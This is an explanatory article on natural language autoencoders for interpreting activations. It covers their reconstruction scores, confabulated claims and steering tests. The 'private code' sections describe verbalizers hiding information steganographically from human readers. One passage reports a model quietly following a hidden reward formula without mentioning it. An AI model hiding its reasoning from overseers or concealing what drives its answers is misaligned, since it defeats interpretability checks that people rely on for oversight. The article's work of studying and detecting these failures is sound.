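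Suppose four descriptions of the activation in the shop case lead to squared errors of 0.20, 0.24, 0.28 and 0.32. The average is 0.26, so training makes the first two more likely and the last two less likely, even if none of the four is good. If none of them mentions that the model reads the date as 5 March, this round of training can't encourage the verbalizer to mention it.

Both models update on the same batch. Within each step, the verbalizer's update treats the reconstructor that scores its descriptions as fixed, but between steps the reconstructor adapts to those descriptions. If the verbalizer uses a phrase consistently, the reconstructor can learn to use it to rebuild the activation, even if the phrase didn't help at the start.

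To stop the writing from changing too much, the training adds a penalty for drifting from the warm-started verbalizer. In outline, the verbalizer maximizes

average of [−‖h − ĥ‖²] − β × KL

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. Here it is the average of log(p_now / p_start) over the verbalizer's descriptions, where p_now is the probability the current verbalizer gives a description and p_start is the probability the warm-started verbalizer gave it. If a word's probability has risen from 0.05 to 0.5, that word contributes log 10, or about 2.3. A word whose probability hasn't changed contributes nothing. The coefficient β controls how strongly training penalizes this divergence. Bazzani and Mossing set it to 0.01 in their NLAs for Qwen3-8B, an open model (*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, 2026).

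The penalty keeps the verbalizer writing in a certain style. "A cracked toaster" is as ordinary a phrase as "a cracked kettle", so the penalty is about the same whichever one the verbalizer writes.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also apply a logarithm to the reward, originally because a few unusually long activations were producing very large errors. They now rescale all activations to length 1, so that reason no longer applies. In informal experiments, training without the logarithm was slower, but the writing was substantially better and more coherent at the same FVE. So two NLAs can have equal reconstruction scores while one is noticeably easier to read.

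### What makes the score attractive

The finished NLAs for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8. Each doubling of the number of training steps raises the score by roughly the same amount. Open models give similar figures. The model card for kitft's Qwen2.5-7B verbalizer, *nla-qwen2.5-7b-L20-av*, lists an FVE of 0.752 on its training mixture of chats and web text. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) repeated the recipe on three open models and reached about 0.75.

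Anthropic chose reconstruction because it doesn't require known answers. Earlier methods trained a model to answer questions about activations, but only questions whose answers researchers already knew, for example because the prompt contained them. An NLA can train on any text that the target model can process. An auditor also doesn't have to decide in advance what to ask, which helps when they have only a vague idea of why a model misbehaved.

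The method also gives each description of an activation its own score, the squared error, whereas a simulation score covers many excerpts. An engineer could sample ten descriptions of the activation at the final full stop and rank them in seconds. The squared error is also a training signal, so more computing power can produce descriptions with lower error without more human work.

Training and using an NLA both take considerable computing power. For Gemma-3-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters, reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 H100 processors and raised the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71. An NLA for a Claude model writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token of a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens.

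Reusing an NLA on retrained versions of its target model would reduce the need to train new ones. Blasi Núñez and colleagues found that this often works after light retraining. The NLA for Qwen2.5-7B reconstructed activations better on 20 versions trained to conceal a secret word than on the original model. It was unusable on Qwen2.5-Coder, which had been trained on trillions more tokens, mostly code. For Llama-3.3-70B, even light retraining to conceal a word lowered the FVE by 0.24 to 0.39 on prompts that asked for the word. An auditor who reuses an NLA should therefore measure the FVE again on the model and prompts under investigation.

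### Chalnev's version

Chalnev (2026), in *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles*, took the idea from translation. A sentence translated into another language and back should come out roughly the same. Chalnev applied this to activations from the middle layer of Qwen3-8B, using a decoder that described each activation in text and an encoder that turned the text back into a vector.

Chalnev's version differs from Anthropic's mainly in the warm start and the penalty. Chalnev first trained the decoder on about 50,000 examples of answering questions about activations and predicting the surrounding tokens, so it never imitated Claude's summaries. The penalty was for drift from the original model, which favors text that this model is likely to produce but doesn't preserve any particular style of description. After 4,000 steps of reinforcement learning, the cosine similarity between original and rebuilt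 activations was around 0.8. With the baseline in the worked example, that would be an FVE of 0.5.

Chalnev then tested whether the descriptions were specific enough to identify their activations. Among 1,000 activations, the correct one was closest to the rebuilt vector 95.7% of the time. Chalnev took this as a sign that the cycle worked, "not that the descriptions are good". When the text was about Alice giving apples to Bob, for instance, the decoder described Sarah giving away marbles.

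The descriptions also left out information that the activations contained. Chalnev compared them with linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained directly on the activations. At the final token of a text, a probe identified the text's sentiment 88.5% of the time, while a language model working from the description identified it 72.5% of the time. The gap was wider in arithmetic. Given the activation at the end of an expression such as "4 * 7 =", the decoder never produced a two-digit answer exactly. Its description included the first digit 52% of the time, while a probe recovered that digit every time. A description could therefore do well at retrieval while omitting an answer that was at least partly present in the activation.

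The comparison favors probes because each one is trained on the one question it is tested on, while a description has to cover everything in 128 tokens. It still shows that picking the right activation out of a thousand is an easy test, since the topic, the sentence structure and a few approximate details are usually enough to pass it.

Chalnev raises a further problem that affects even correct descriptions. If the decoder can work out the text from the activation, it can continue the reasoning itself. A description of an activation halfway through a calculation might give the right answer because the decoder finished the calculation. In the shop case, the verbalizer is a copy of the model that misreads dates. If it recovered "3/5" from the activation, it could misread the date itself and report "5 March", whether or not the target model had already done so at that point.

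### What the objective leaves out

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that their training objective doesn't guarantee the kind of explanation they want. They write that "nothing in this objective constrains the NLA explanation z to be human-readable". The explanation needn't even be related in meaning to what the activation contains. They nevertheless find that the descriptions become more informative during training and help a model investigator in an auditing game.

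The objective doesn't reward brevity either. *NLA explanations can be shortened without harming* reports training NLAs for Qwen3-8B with a small penalty for each token. The descriptions became about 40% shorter, with a fairly small loss of FVE. A reader with limited time would probably prefer the shorter version, but without the penalty, the objective favors the longer one if the extra words help the reconstructor at all.

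Some true and useful information earns no reward even in principle. Lek and colleagues show this with an activation that is equally likely to point right, left, up or down. Suppose a description truthfully says that the direction is horizontal. It has ruled out half of the possibilities, but the reconstructor still has to output a single vector. If it guesses right, the squared error is 0 half of the time and 4 the other half, an average of 2. If it guesses up, the error is 2 every time. Without the description, the best average is also 2. In general, for activations and reconstructions of length 1, the lowest achievable error is

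2 − 2‖μ‖

where μ is the average of all the activations that fit the description. A description improves the best possible score only if it makes this average longer, and "horizontal" leaves it at zero. Real activations are unlikely to cancel out so neatly. But a description that narrows the possibilities can still get less credit than the same narrowing would be worth to a person, who can keep two possibilities in mind and go on to test them.

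### A private code

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worried that the models might learn one of two ways to reconstruct activations well without explaining anything. In the first, the verbalizer writes strings of tokens that mean nothing to a person, and the reconstructor learns to decode them. They call this steganography, which means hiding a message inside other text.

Such a code could be very efficient. Each token from a vocabulary of 150,000 can carry about 17 bits of information. Readable English uses only a fraction of that capacity, because grammar and meaning rule out most tokens at any point. Reinforcement learning creates an incentive to use the rest.

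The warm start is the main obstacle to the verbalizer and reconstructor developing a code. It makes the verbalizer write coherent summaries from the beginning and teaches the reconstructor to interpret them, so a code would have to develop from English that already works. The drift penalty then discourages each departure from that English. In early experiments without the warm start, some runs degenerated into garbled text while the FVE kept rising, so the score alone would not have revealed the problem.

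Neither safeguard is permanent. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues haven't seen their NLAs degenerate into a code, but they think enough optimization would probably produce one eventually. A subtle code would also be hard to prevent with a penalty. If the verbalizer wrote "complaint" for dates that the model reads in the American format and "grievance" for other dates, the text would stay fluent, the penalty would be small, and the engineer would see no mention of dates. Paraphrasing the descriptions and scoring them again can expose such a code.

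### Copying out the input

In the second degenerate solution, the verbalizer reproduces the text that the target model was reading. This would work well because the reconstructor is a truncated copy of the target model, so given the same text, it can repeat much of the computation that produced the activation. Chalnev makes the same point about the encoder and considers the pressure to guess the context to be the method's central problem.

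A description can omit the target model's mistaken conclusion and still allow an accurate reconstruction if the reconstructor draws the same conclusion. For example, if the target model reads 3/5 as 5 March, a reconstructor made from the same model probably does too. The description can then simply quote "bought on 3/5", and the reconstructor will include the misreading in the rebuilt activation. The engineer, who would read 3/5 as 3 May, can't tell from the description that the model misread the date.

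In Anthropic's NLAs, the verbalizer can't copy the whole input during training, because descriptions are under 500 tokens and the training activations come from longer contexts. It also has to recover the words from one activation, which may not preserve them exactly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that, with so little room, describing the model's internal processing may help reconstruction more than quoting does. They find that some descriptions quote sentences from the context verbatim, though this doesn't dominate. The length limit doesn't prevent copying when the input is as short as the kettle complaint, which would fit into a description many times over.

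Bazzani and Mossing measured how copying changes when the verbalizer gets more activations. Descriptions from their standard NLA, which gets one activation, shared a run of 2.8 consecutive tokens with the source text on average. A version that got the activations of 12 consecutive tokens averaged 11.2 and had an FVE of about 0.8. They then trained a reconstructor on the last 12 tokens of the source text instead of a description, and it reached an FVE of 0.64.

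Bazzani and Mossing don't consider copying a major problem at present, because the version that copied more did about as well as the standard one on most of their other tests. But a dozen words that the engineer already has on the screen can produce a score of about 0.64, which is within the range that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report for their finished NLAs. The models and texts differ, so the figures aren't strictly comparable.

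## Whether false descriptions can score as well as true ones

A description that replaces the customer's cracked kettle with a toaster should lose very little of its reconstruction score. Experiments can show how much false content real NLA descriptions can contain and still score well. Researchers have trained an NLA on false examples, deleted or altered single claims in finished descriptions, and had a reconstructor choose between a description and a slightly falsified copy.

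### Training on false examples

Zhang and Turner trained NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B with Anthropic's released code and changed only the warm start. The control run used Claude's usual guesses. For the other run, they told Claude to work out the same features but write related nonsense instead. Given a notice for a workshop on arpilleras, a Latin American textile art, Claude wrote that the craft came from Portuguese fishing villages in the 14th century.

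After supervised training, the reconstructor reached a much lower FVE on Claude's false descriptions (0.33) than on the ordinary ones (0.61). Reinforcement learning closed nearly all of this gap, and the finished NLAs reached 0.68 and 0.70. With a variance baseline of 0.8, these scores correspond to reconstructions about 29° and 28° from the originals. A later baseline run reached only about 0.67, so the remaining gap of 0.02 may just be variation between runs.

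Zhang and Turner had Claude Opus 4.8 split the descriptions of 1,000 new texts into claims and give each claim a truth score from 0 to 1, with generous partial credit. The average score was 7.6% for the control NLA and 0.7% for the NLA with the false start. Zhang and Turner call the remaining 99.3% implausible rather than false, because a claim that doesn't fit the text could still be true of the model's internal state. The two NLAs are almost equally good by Anthropic's standard of accurate reconstruction.

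One of the test texts recommends doing a manual exercise after using a squat machine, and breaks off at "exer". The control NLA described marketing for rehabilitation equipment for elderly people. The NLA with the false start described a book about exercise for recovery programs. Both got the fragment "exer" right but were wrong about nearly all the details.

The experiment shows that a tenfold difference in accuracy can barely change the FVE, at least for a small model and a small training set of 20,000 documents. But more than 92% of even the control's claims were implausible, so the experiment compared a mostly wrong NLA with an almost entirely wrong one. It doesn't show how an accurate NLA would score.

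Reinforcement learning can change the content of descriptions enough to correct them, as Zhang and Turner showed with two more warm starts. In one, every example ended with the irrelevant sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." The verbalizer learned to add the sentence every time, and reinforcement learning removed it completely within 100 of about 780 steps. In the other, Claude worked a love of Carthage into the examples themselves, such as by comparing a list to the city's merchant networks. The share of descriptions that mentioned Carthage fell to 9% within 100 steps and to 0.6% within 200.

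Reinforcement learning rewrites descriptions to remove words that take up space without helping the reconstructor, such as a sentence that appears in every description and so gives no clue to which activation is being described. But a false claim can help if it varies with the activation. If a verbalizer wrote "toaster" for every kettle and "lamp" for every toaster, both words would be wrong, but a reconstructor could learn what each one stood for.

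### A few true words, or useful falsehoods

Zhang and Turner suggest that a few true words may account for most of the score. Even when they told Claude to make every statement false, it almost always quoted the end of the text correctly. The last token seems to matter a great deal. *Some observations about NLA explanations* examines an NLA for Gemma 3 12B on 40,000 tokens from web text and chats. The NLA's descriptions nearly always have three parts, covering the type of document, a quotation from nearby text, and the final token. Deleting the part about the final token raised the reconstruction error much more than deleting the other two parts together. Zhang and Turner also trained an NLA on only the last paragraph of Claude's guesses, and it reached an FVE of 0.67.

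How much the last token matters probably depends on which token it is. According to *Some observations about NLA explanations*, activations at whole words are easy to reconstruct, while those at spaces and punctuation marks are hard. A model that has just read "rhythmic" is probably representing something about rhythm, but after a full stop it could be representing almost anything. The engineer at the shop is looking at a full stop, so reconstruction there would depend more on the rest of the description.

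Zhang and Turner also suggest that the falsehoods themselves may carry information. They compare this to subliminal learning, in which a language model that favors a certain animal generates numbers, and another model trained on those numbers comes to favor the same animal. Claude's lies may likewise have varied with the text in a pattern that a reconstructor can learn to use.

A quick follow-up to their study shows that different kinds of text can get the same score. Its warm start taught the verbalizer to quote the last 64 tokens of the text, which the verbalizer did badly. Before reinforcement learning, its FVE was 0.19, compared with 0.35 for an ordinary warm start. After reinforcement learning, both NLAs scored about 0.67. The one trained to quote now invented passages that often resembled the source. For a text about paleo diet recipes, it made up a passage about a vegetarian paleo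 cookbook that ended on the correct token.

Deleting a false claim should distinguish between the two explanations. The reconstruction should get worse if false claims carry information, but not if the score comes from a few true words.

### Deleting claims

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran this test on the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6. They had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract the claims that can be checked against the source text, judge whether the text supports each one, and sort them by how specific they are. For a text on Korean history, a claim about the theme might be that the text concerns records of the Joseon dynasty, a claim about an entity might be that it mentions a certain king, and a claim about a detail might be that it contains a particular quotation.

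In the figures that Zhang and Turner cite, the text supported 64% of the claims about themes, 28% of those about entities and 24% of those about details. Even the false claims were usually related to the subject. One description of the Korean text named a specific, plausible historical source that the text never mentions. Zhang and Turner point out that this NLA is far more accurate than theirs but has a lower FVE, 0.61. FVEs for different models aren't strictly comparable, but this result counts against using FVE to choose the more truthful of two NLAs.

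The researchers then deleted claims one at a time and measured the reconstruction error. Deleting true claims raised the error more, on average, than deleting false ones. Deleting false claims related to the text raised it more than deleting unrelated ones. Both explanations therefore seem partly right, since true claims contribute more but false claims on the right subject also contribute.

These averages are of little use for checking a single claim. The trends were noisy on individual texts, and Fraser-Taliante and colleagues conclude that the reconstructor is only a weak verifier. Part of the difference between true and false claims may also come from how specific they are. Claims about themes are true more often than claims about details, and they probably also do more to determine the activation. Deleting them would then reduce reconstruction fidelity more, even if truth itself had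 no effect. A fairer test would compare true and false claims of the same specificity.

Šekrst and Geld argue that the results reflect closeness to the text, not truth. They write that a measure of truth would score all false claims alike, whereas this score is higher for those that are nearly right. They also note that if training discouraged false claims, they should become rarer as it goes on. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat in Anthropic's runs, and Lek and colleagues found that it rose in theirs.

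Repetition is a more practical guide. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues described the last ten tokens of each text and found that recurring claims were more likely to be true. They give those claims more weight, and the engineer could do the same. But neighboring activations have much in common, so agreement among the ten descriptions is not independent evidence. If the verbalizer misinterprets something that all ten activations contain, it may repeat the mistake in every description.

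### Altering claims

Deleting a claim makes the description shorter as well as less informative. *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, by Hiskias Dingeto, uses a more controlled test that replaces one claim with a false alternative and leaves the rest unchanged. If the reconstruction gets clearly worse, the original claim is grounded, meaning the reconstruction depends on it, though the claim may still be false.

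The measure of reconstruction is a cosine similarity rescaled so that chance is 0 and a perfect reconstruction is 1:

r = (cosine − chance) / (1 − chance)

Here "chance" is the average cosine between reconstructions and activations that don't belong to them. A claim counts as grounded if altering it lowers r by more than a threshold.

Dingeto applied the test to 1,517 specific claims from a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. The descriptions reconstructed well, with an average r of 0.84, but only 2.1% of the claims were grounded at a threshold of 0.05 (95% interval 1.5% to 2.9%). The share was 4.2% at a threshold of 0.02 and 1.6% at 0.10.

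These percentages are lower bounds, because the test misses a lot. When Dingeto checked it on a topic that the activation was known to encode, it detected the topic only 28% of the time. The threshold is also high for a change to one claim among several. Chance is almost exactly 0 for this NLA, so a drop in r from 0.84 to 0.79 means that the reconstruction ends up about 5° further from the original. If a description mentions the same fact twice, altering one mention may also have little effect, because the other still conveys the fact.

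The result also depends on whether the editor changes only the intended claim. Dingeto tried two models as editors, and one often rewrote the surrounding words too, which made claims look grounded about seven times as often. The final audit used an editor that changed only the intended claim 99.3% of the time.

Dingeto argues that few specific claims affect the reconstruction because the activation mostly doesn't contain the specifics. Linear probes recovered specific facts from single activations with about 6% accuracy, after correcting for chance, and the general subject with about 18%. The verbalizer has learned to write in a style full of names and quotations, so it makes them up when the activation doesn't supply them. Because the reconstructor hardly uses these details, getting them wrong barely lowers the verbalizer's score.

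Sampling more descriptions helps only slightly. When Dingeto had a judge choose the most truthful of five, the share of false claims fell from 74.7% to 68.8%. When the verbalizer was rewarded for grounded claims, its reward went up because it restructured its sentences, but the audit found no more grounded claims than before.

### Private codes

On real text, it is hard to tell a useless false claim from one that the reconstructor has learned to decode. Dingeto therefore built an artificial setting in which the truth is always known. Dingeto trained a small language model on 120,000 stories made from a template with slots for a character's name, a place, an object, an activity and an ending. The NLA describes an activation recorded after the name, place and object have appeared, but before the activity or the ending.

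In one story, Mia is in a forest with a compass. The NLA's description instead had her at a market with a mirror, and later painting, yet the reconstruction was excellent (r = 0.94). Altering the true name "Mia" lowered r by only 0.01, while altering "market" lowered it by 0.10, "mirror" by 0.11 and "paint" by 0.14. The reconstruction therefore depended on the false words. Mia's activity comes later in the story, so the activation could not have contained it, and "paint" must have stood for something else.

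Dingeto calls such words private codes. They developed in all five runs with standard training, even though the warm start had used correct descriptions. To confirm that the codes were private, Dingeto scored the same descriptions with an independent reconstructor that had never seen the verbalizer's output. In the slots with codes, the share of grounded claims fell from 53–89% to 8–23%. True claims remained grounded, so the drop wasn't due to the independent reconstructor being worse overall.

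Some of these codes replaced facts that the verbalizer could have reported. In a second group of stories, set in a marketplace, probes could recover certain facts from the activation 55% to 72% of the time, but the verbalizer stated them correctly only 15% to 26% of the time. When Dingeto retrained the target model to keep the name, place and object easy to read from the activation, new NLAs reported them almost perfectly and no codes appeared. This approach, however, requires changing the model under investigation and deciding in advance which facts matter.

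Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for codes in the Claude NLAs and found little sign of them. They paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled the bullet points and translated the text into French. Each change lowered the FVE only slightly, and the drop didn't grow during training. Making the descriptions more coherent or summarizing them in a few sentences lowered it much more, but those changes also remove information.

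Dingeto obtained similar results for the released Qwen NLA:

| Change to the description | Reconstruction score (r) |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| Paraphrase | 0.75 |
| Mask function words such as "the" and "of" | 0.72 |
| Replace words with synonyms | 0.70 |
| Shuffle the words | 0.32 |
| Mask content words | 0.04 |

The score therefore depends mostly on what the description means, so a code that relies on exact wording is unlikely to contribute much to it. Denamganaï reached the same conclusion using paraphrases written by a model that had not trained with the NLA. The median paraphrase moved the reconstruction only 2.1% as far as substituting a description of a different activation would. However, about 5% of the paraphrases moved it much further, and these can't be identified from their text.

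But paraphrase and translation can't detect a code that uses false meanings rather than odd wording. If a verbalizer wrote "market" whenever the story took place in a forest, a translator would turn "market" into "marché", and a reconstructor that knows French could decode it just as well. The translated description would still put Mia in the wrong place. Zhang and Turner suspect something close to this in their NLA with the false start.

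Swapping in another reconstructor is a better test for such codes, and some evidence comes from real NLAs. Denamganaï cites an experiment by Audrey Anurin in which one model's reconstructor was given descriptions from another model's verbalizer. The descriptions remained usable, but the swap removed roughly 20% to 60% of the gain from reinforcement learning. This doesn't show how much of the loss came from false meanings, since a verbalizer and its reconstructor could also adapt to each other's style while the descriptions stayed true. Finding out would require repeating Dingeto's comparison claim by claim.

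### Choosing between rival descriptions

An overseer who reads a description wants to know which of several possible accounts of the model is true. Denamganaï distinguishes two abilities that this might involve. Identification is matching a description to its activation, and discrimination is telling true from false descriptions of the same activation. NLA training compares each reconstruction with one activation and never presents a false description as an alternative, so it doesn't directly train the verbalizer to rule out false descriptions.

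Denamganaï tested both abilities on a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, using activations taken near the end of real chat conversations. The reconstructor served as the judge, and the candidate whose reconstruction came closest to the real activation won. This test is generous because the judge had trained with the verbalizer and had access to the real activation, which a human overseer couldn't read.

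The descriptions won all 320 comparisons in the identification test, but only 60.2% in the discrimination test, where the 95% interval of 47.1% to 72.8% includes chance. For the discrimination test, another model made each competing description by falsifying one claim and leaving at least 96% of the words unchanged. In one case, it replaced "trademark" with "copyright" in a description of a user asking about trademark compliance. Falsifying two or four claims didn't make the choice clearly easier.

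Denamganaï picked the right activation out of 40 about as often with the rival descriptions (94.9% of the time) as with the originals (95.0%).

Geometry explains why the change is so hard to detect. The reconstruction from the original description was already about 22° away from the real activation. Changing one token moved the reconstruction by 1.6°, almost at right angles to the existing error. By Pythagoras, which is accurate enough for small angles, the new error is

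√(22² + 1.6²) ≈ 22.06°

The false claim therefore added about 0.06° to an error of 22°. A light paraphrase that kept every claim true added 1.78° on average, about 30 times as much. An engineer who sampled several descriptions of the same activation and kept the one with the lowest error would largely be selecting for wording.

The score may still weakly favor true descriptions. The original description won about half the time against versions in which a word had been replaced mechanically, without making sure that the result was false (48.0% to 50.9% across six replacement methods). It won slightly more often against deliberately falsified versions, although the difference is barely significant.

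The 60.2% figure measures how well the reconstructor recognizes true claims only if the original descriptions were true. In Dingeto's audit, about three quarters of the claims in a random sample were false. If the same share of the claims that Denamganaï altered were already false, most comparisons were between two false claims, and a reconstructor judging by truth could only guess. Guessing in 75% of cases and choosing correctly in about 91% of the rest would also give 60.2% overall. This calculation is speculative because the two studies used different texts and the reconstructor may favor its partner's false claims over those from another source. But it means the result can't settle how well the reconstructor recognizes a true claim until someone checks the original claims against the conversations.

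All the claims tested here were about the conversation, so an overseer could check them by reading it. Denamganaï regards this as the easy case and leaves open how well the NLA would do on claims about the model's intentions.

### Identifying without explaining

Šekrst and Geld argue that these failures follow from what the reconstruction score measures. They divide a description into identifying clauses, which pick out an internal state, and characterizing clauses, which describe what the state does. In their example, a state is described as being active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and as the model deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only those words to locate the state, so the part about softening bad news, which is the explanation, may contribute nothing to the reconstruction.

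Suppose someone replaces part of a description with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class. The score changes only as much as the new words change the reconstruction. Two descriptions that lead to the same reconstruction therefore get the same score, even if one is true and the other is false. Suppressing the state they describe could distinguish them, because they imply different results.

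This is logically correct, so a high score can't guarantee a true explanation. But it doesn't show how often high-scoring explanations are false. The reconstructor began as a copy of the target model and could already interpret English words. If the model in the shop case represents the date as 5 March strongly enough, a true description with "5 March" should lead to a better reconstruction than a false one with "3 May", even though the score doesn't measure truth.

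The experiments on single claims suggest that this advantage is usually tiny, but none of them tested a characterizing clause, which is a claim about what a state does. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims about the text, and Dingeto and Denamganaï altered such claims. Nobody has measured whether the reconstructor is better or worse at detecting a false claim about what a state does than a false claim about the text. Šekrst and Geld therefore have a sound argument against treating the score as proof that a description is true, but only indirect evidence about its value as a clue.

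### Steering with edited descriptions

The best reply to Šekrst and Geld comes from experiments in which an edited description changes what the model does. In the couplet experiment, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the "rabbit" and "mouse" versions of the description through the reconstructor, R, and took the difference between the two resulting activations:

Δ = R(edited) − R(original)

They then added this direction to the model's real activation h at the end of the first line:

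h + α‖h‖ × Δ/‖Δ‖

α is the strength of the push, as a fraction of the activation's length. The rhyme on "rabbit" disappeared at α = 0.5 and above, but the steering worked as intended only about half the time.

The edit contains the word "mouse", so it may simply make the model more likely to write that word. A second experiment avoids this problem. The researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but the system prompt included a formula that rewarded even numbers. The model nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steered with the difference, the model gave odd numbers much more often. Steering in random directions had less effect. The edit didn't name any odd number, so it seems to have changed how the model treated the reward. But the original behavior is fragile, and Fraser-Taliente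 and colleagues couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

These results are hard to explain if the descriptions are labels that only the reconstructor can use. The target model never trained with the NLA, yet it responded to the edited directions roughly as an English reader would expect.

Šekrst and Geld accept this and reply that the evidence comes from steering, not from the reconstruction score. The word "mouse" leads the reconstructor to a region of activation space, and someone has to watch the model's behavior to find out what that region does. A different word that led to the same region would have scored equally well. They also offer a weaker interpretation of the second experiment, that the added direction may act like an extra instruction that even numbers carry a penalty. In that case, the model's response doesn't show that the original state was a belief about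 rewards.

Steering also scales up the difference between the two reconstructions until it has an effect, while the score counts that difference at its original size, so a direction can steer a model even when the corresponding claim hardly affects the score. With α = 0.5, the added vector is half as long as the whole activation. In Denamganaï's experiment, changing one token moved the reconstruction by about 3% of its length. The rabbit edit changed many words, so it must have moved the reconstruction further.

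Steering also tests the edited claim more directly than the original one. Suppose the engineer changed the invented white jacket in the couplet's description to a red one and steered the model strongly in that direction. The model might well start writing about red jackets, but this wouldn't show that it had been thinking about a white jacket before. The evidence for the rabbit is better, because the model ended the line on "rabbit" without steering.

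A stricter test replaces the model's activation with the reconstruction from the edited description, without amplifying the difference. This had no effect on the rhyme in Claude Opus 4.6, but it consistently produced "mouse" in Claude Haiku 3.5, as long as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used an NLA for the layer where earlier work had located the planning. The description in Opus may still be true, because the plan may be spread over several tokens or matter more at another layer.

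Šekrst and Geld propose turning this method into a routine check on characterizing clauses. An auditor would edit the clause and run both versions through the reconstructor. If the reconstruction didn't change, the score wouldn't support the clause, and the auditor would mark it as unverified. If it did change, the auditor would steer the model with the difference between the two reconstructions and see whether its behavior changed as the clause predicts. Based on Dingeto's figures, few specific claims would get past the first step.

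In the shop case, the engineer would change "5 March" to "3 May" in the description and, if the reconstruction changed, steer the model with the difference between the two reconstructions. If the model then granted the refund, the date would be a likely factor in its decision. The engineer should also steer the model equally strongly with unrelated changes, such as "kettle" to "toaster". If those also produced a refund, the first result would be only weak evidence about the date.

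## What gets better and worse as reconstruction improves

Steering tests one claim at a time, so it isn't practical for checking every description. A reconstruction score takes very little computation by comparison. Even an imperfect score would be worth using if it correlated with the qualities people want in a description, and researchers can test whether it does by measuring those qualities directly on a limited sample.

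They can save copies of an NLA at intervals during training, called checkpoints, and see whether its descriptions improve as its FVE rises. They can also compare separately trained NLAs. The two methods can lead to opposite conclusions. In an invented example, the engineer at the shop follows two NLAs through training. NLA A's FVE rises from 0.35 to 0.70, and the share of wrongful refusals it helps the engineer explain rises from 20% to 30%. NLA B's FVE rises from 0.30 to 0.60, and the share it helps explain rises from 30% to 45%. Each NLA helps explain more refusals as its FVE rises, but if the engineer chose the finished NLA with the higher FVE, it would be NLA A, which helps explain fewer refusals than NLA B.

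Agreement within a run is also easy to get by accident, because anything that drifts in one direction during training will correlate with the FVE. Suppose the FVE grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, as it roughly does, and some unrelated quantity grows linearly. Over 16 evenly spaced checkpoints, their correlation is 0.94.

### Usefulness during training

Anthropic reports that explanations become more informative as reconstruction improves, based on five evaluations in which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could anticipate what an activation should contain. The tasks include classifying the text and inferring a user's gender or occupation. In another, the target model reads about 30 multiple-choice questions, each with a black square beside one option, and the explanation has to reveal whether the squares mark right or wrong answers.

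Scores rose with FVE for all three Claude NLAs, but some gains were small. On classification, the Opus 4.6 NLA went from 83% after the warm start to 86%, so reconstruction training removed less than a fifth of the remaining errors. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that the missing information may be absent from the activation or hard to put into words, or that the evaluation may be noisy. They also note that a language model given the full text would probably do well on all five tasks. The evaluations can show whether one checkpoint conveys more than another, but not whether the engineer, who has the text, would gain anything.

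In a related experiment, more reconstruction training didn't consistently make the verbalizer a better starting point for other activation-reading tasks. It should have if it taught the verbalizer to read activations better in general. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained four checkpoints of the Opus 4.6 verbalizer to answer specific questions about an activation, such as what language the text is in. All four did better than a copy of Opus 4.6 without NLA training, but the warm-started checkpoint sometimes beat the later ones. Rewording a question could shift the scores by 10%, so small differences between checkpoints mean little.

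Lek and colleagues used a stricter test of usefulness when they trained NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-12B and Apertus-v1.5-8B. They paired 1,316 texts with close neighbors that give the opposite answer to some question. "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book", for example, differ on who lent the book. A judge, the language model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, answers the question from a description alone, and the score is

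S = log [p(correct | own description) / p(correct | neighbor's description)]

A description that mentions only that a book was lent scores zero, because it fits both texts equally well. To score above zero, it has to identify who lent the book.

Average S rose from 0.6–1.1 after the warm start, depending on the model, to 1.2–2.4 later. Without a description the judge could only guess, so the part of S that comes from a text's own description converts to a typical probability for the correct answer, which was about 60–67% after the warm start and 68–82% later. Most of the rise in S came from the neighbor's description. The neighbor has the opposite answer, so a clearer description of it should push the judge away from the first text's answer, and the logarithm magnifies small probabilities. The rise therefore doesn't mean that descriptions became more misleading.

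These gains came early. The scores leveled off after about 200 updates, in runs that lasted 1,600.

### Confabulation and writing defects

The writing in the Claude NLAs' descriptions got steadily worse during training, while their rate of false claims stayed roughly flat. In smaller models, the rate of false claims has gone up. In Zhang and Turner's ordinary run, for example, the plausibility of claims fell from 21% after the warm start to 7.6%.

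Lek and colleagues separated these outcomes by giving each judge only the material it needed. The usefulness judge receives a description and a question. A second judge receives the description and the source text, splits the description into claims, and marks each as supported, contradicted or unsupported. It must quote the source when it marks a claim as supported or contradicted. A third judge receives only the description and counts writing defects such as unfinished sentences, contradictions and repetition.

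One of their examples fails with both of the last two judges. According to the source, Jonn Hart is the stage name of a singer whose real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description gives three different real names, Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell. The second judge marks them as contradicted by the source, and the third marks them as inconsistent with each other. Two of the surnames share letters with the real one. A reconstructor might use that, but a person reading the description couldn't tell which letters were right.

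As FVE rose, both the share of unsupported or contradicted claims, R, and the number of writing defects per description, D, increased. Lek and colleagues combined them into an index relative to the warm start:

I = ½ [R / R(start) + D / D(start)]

The correlation between FVE and this index was 0.78 for Qwen, 0.96 for Gemma and 0.90 for Apertus. Any two measures that both rise steadily would correlate about this strongly. Descriptions got worse while reconstruction got better, but the correlations do not show that better reconstruction requires worse descriptions, and Lek and colleagues leave that question open.

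The rise in the index also comes mostly from writing defects. Late in training, descriptions had 0.71 to 1.00 more writing defects than after the warm start, so defects had roughly doubled or tripled. The share of bad claims was already high and rose by at most 11 percentage points. An increase from 73% to 84% multiplies R by only 1.15.

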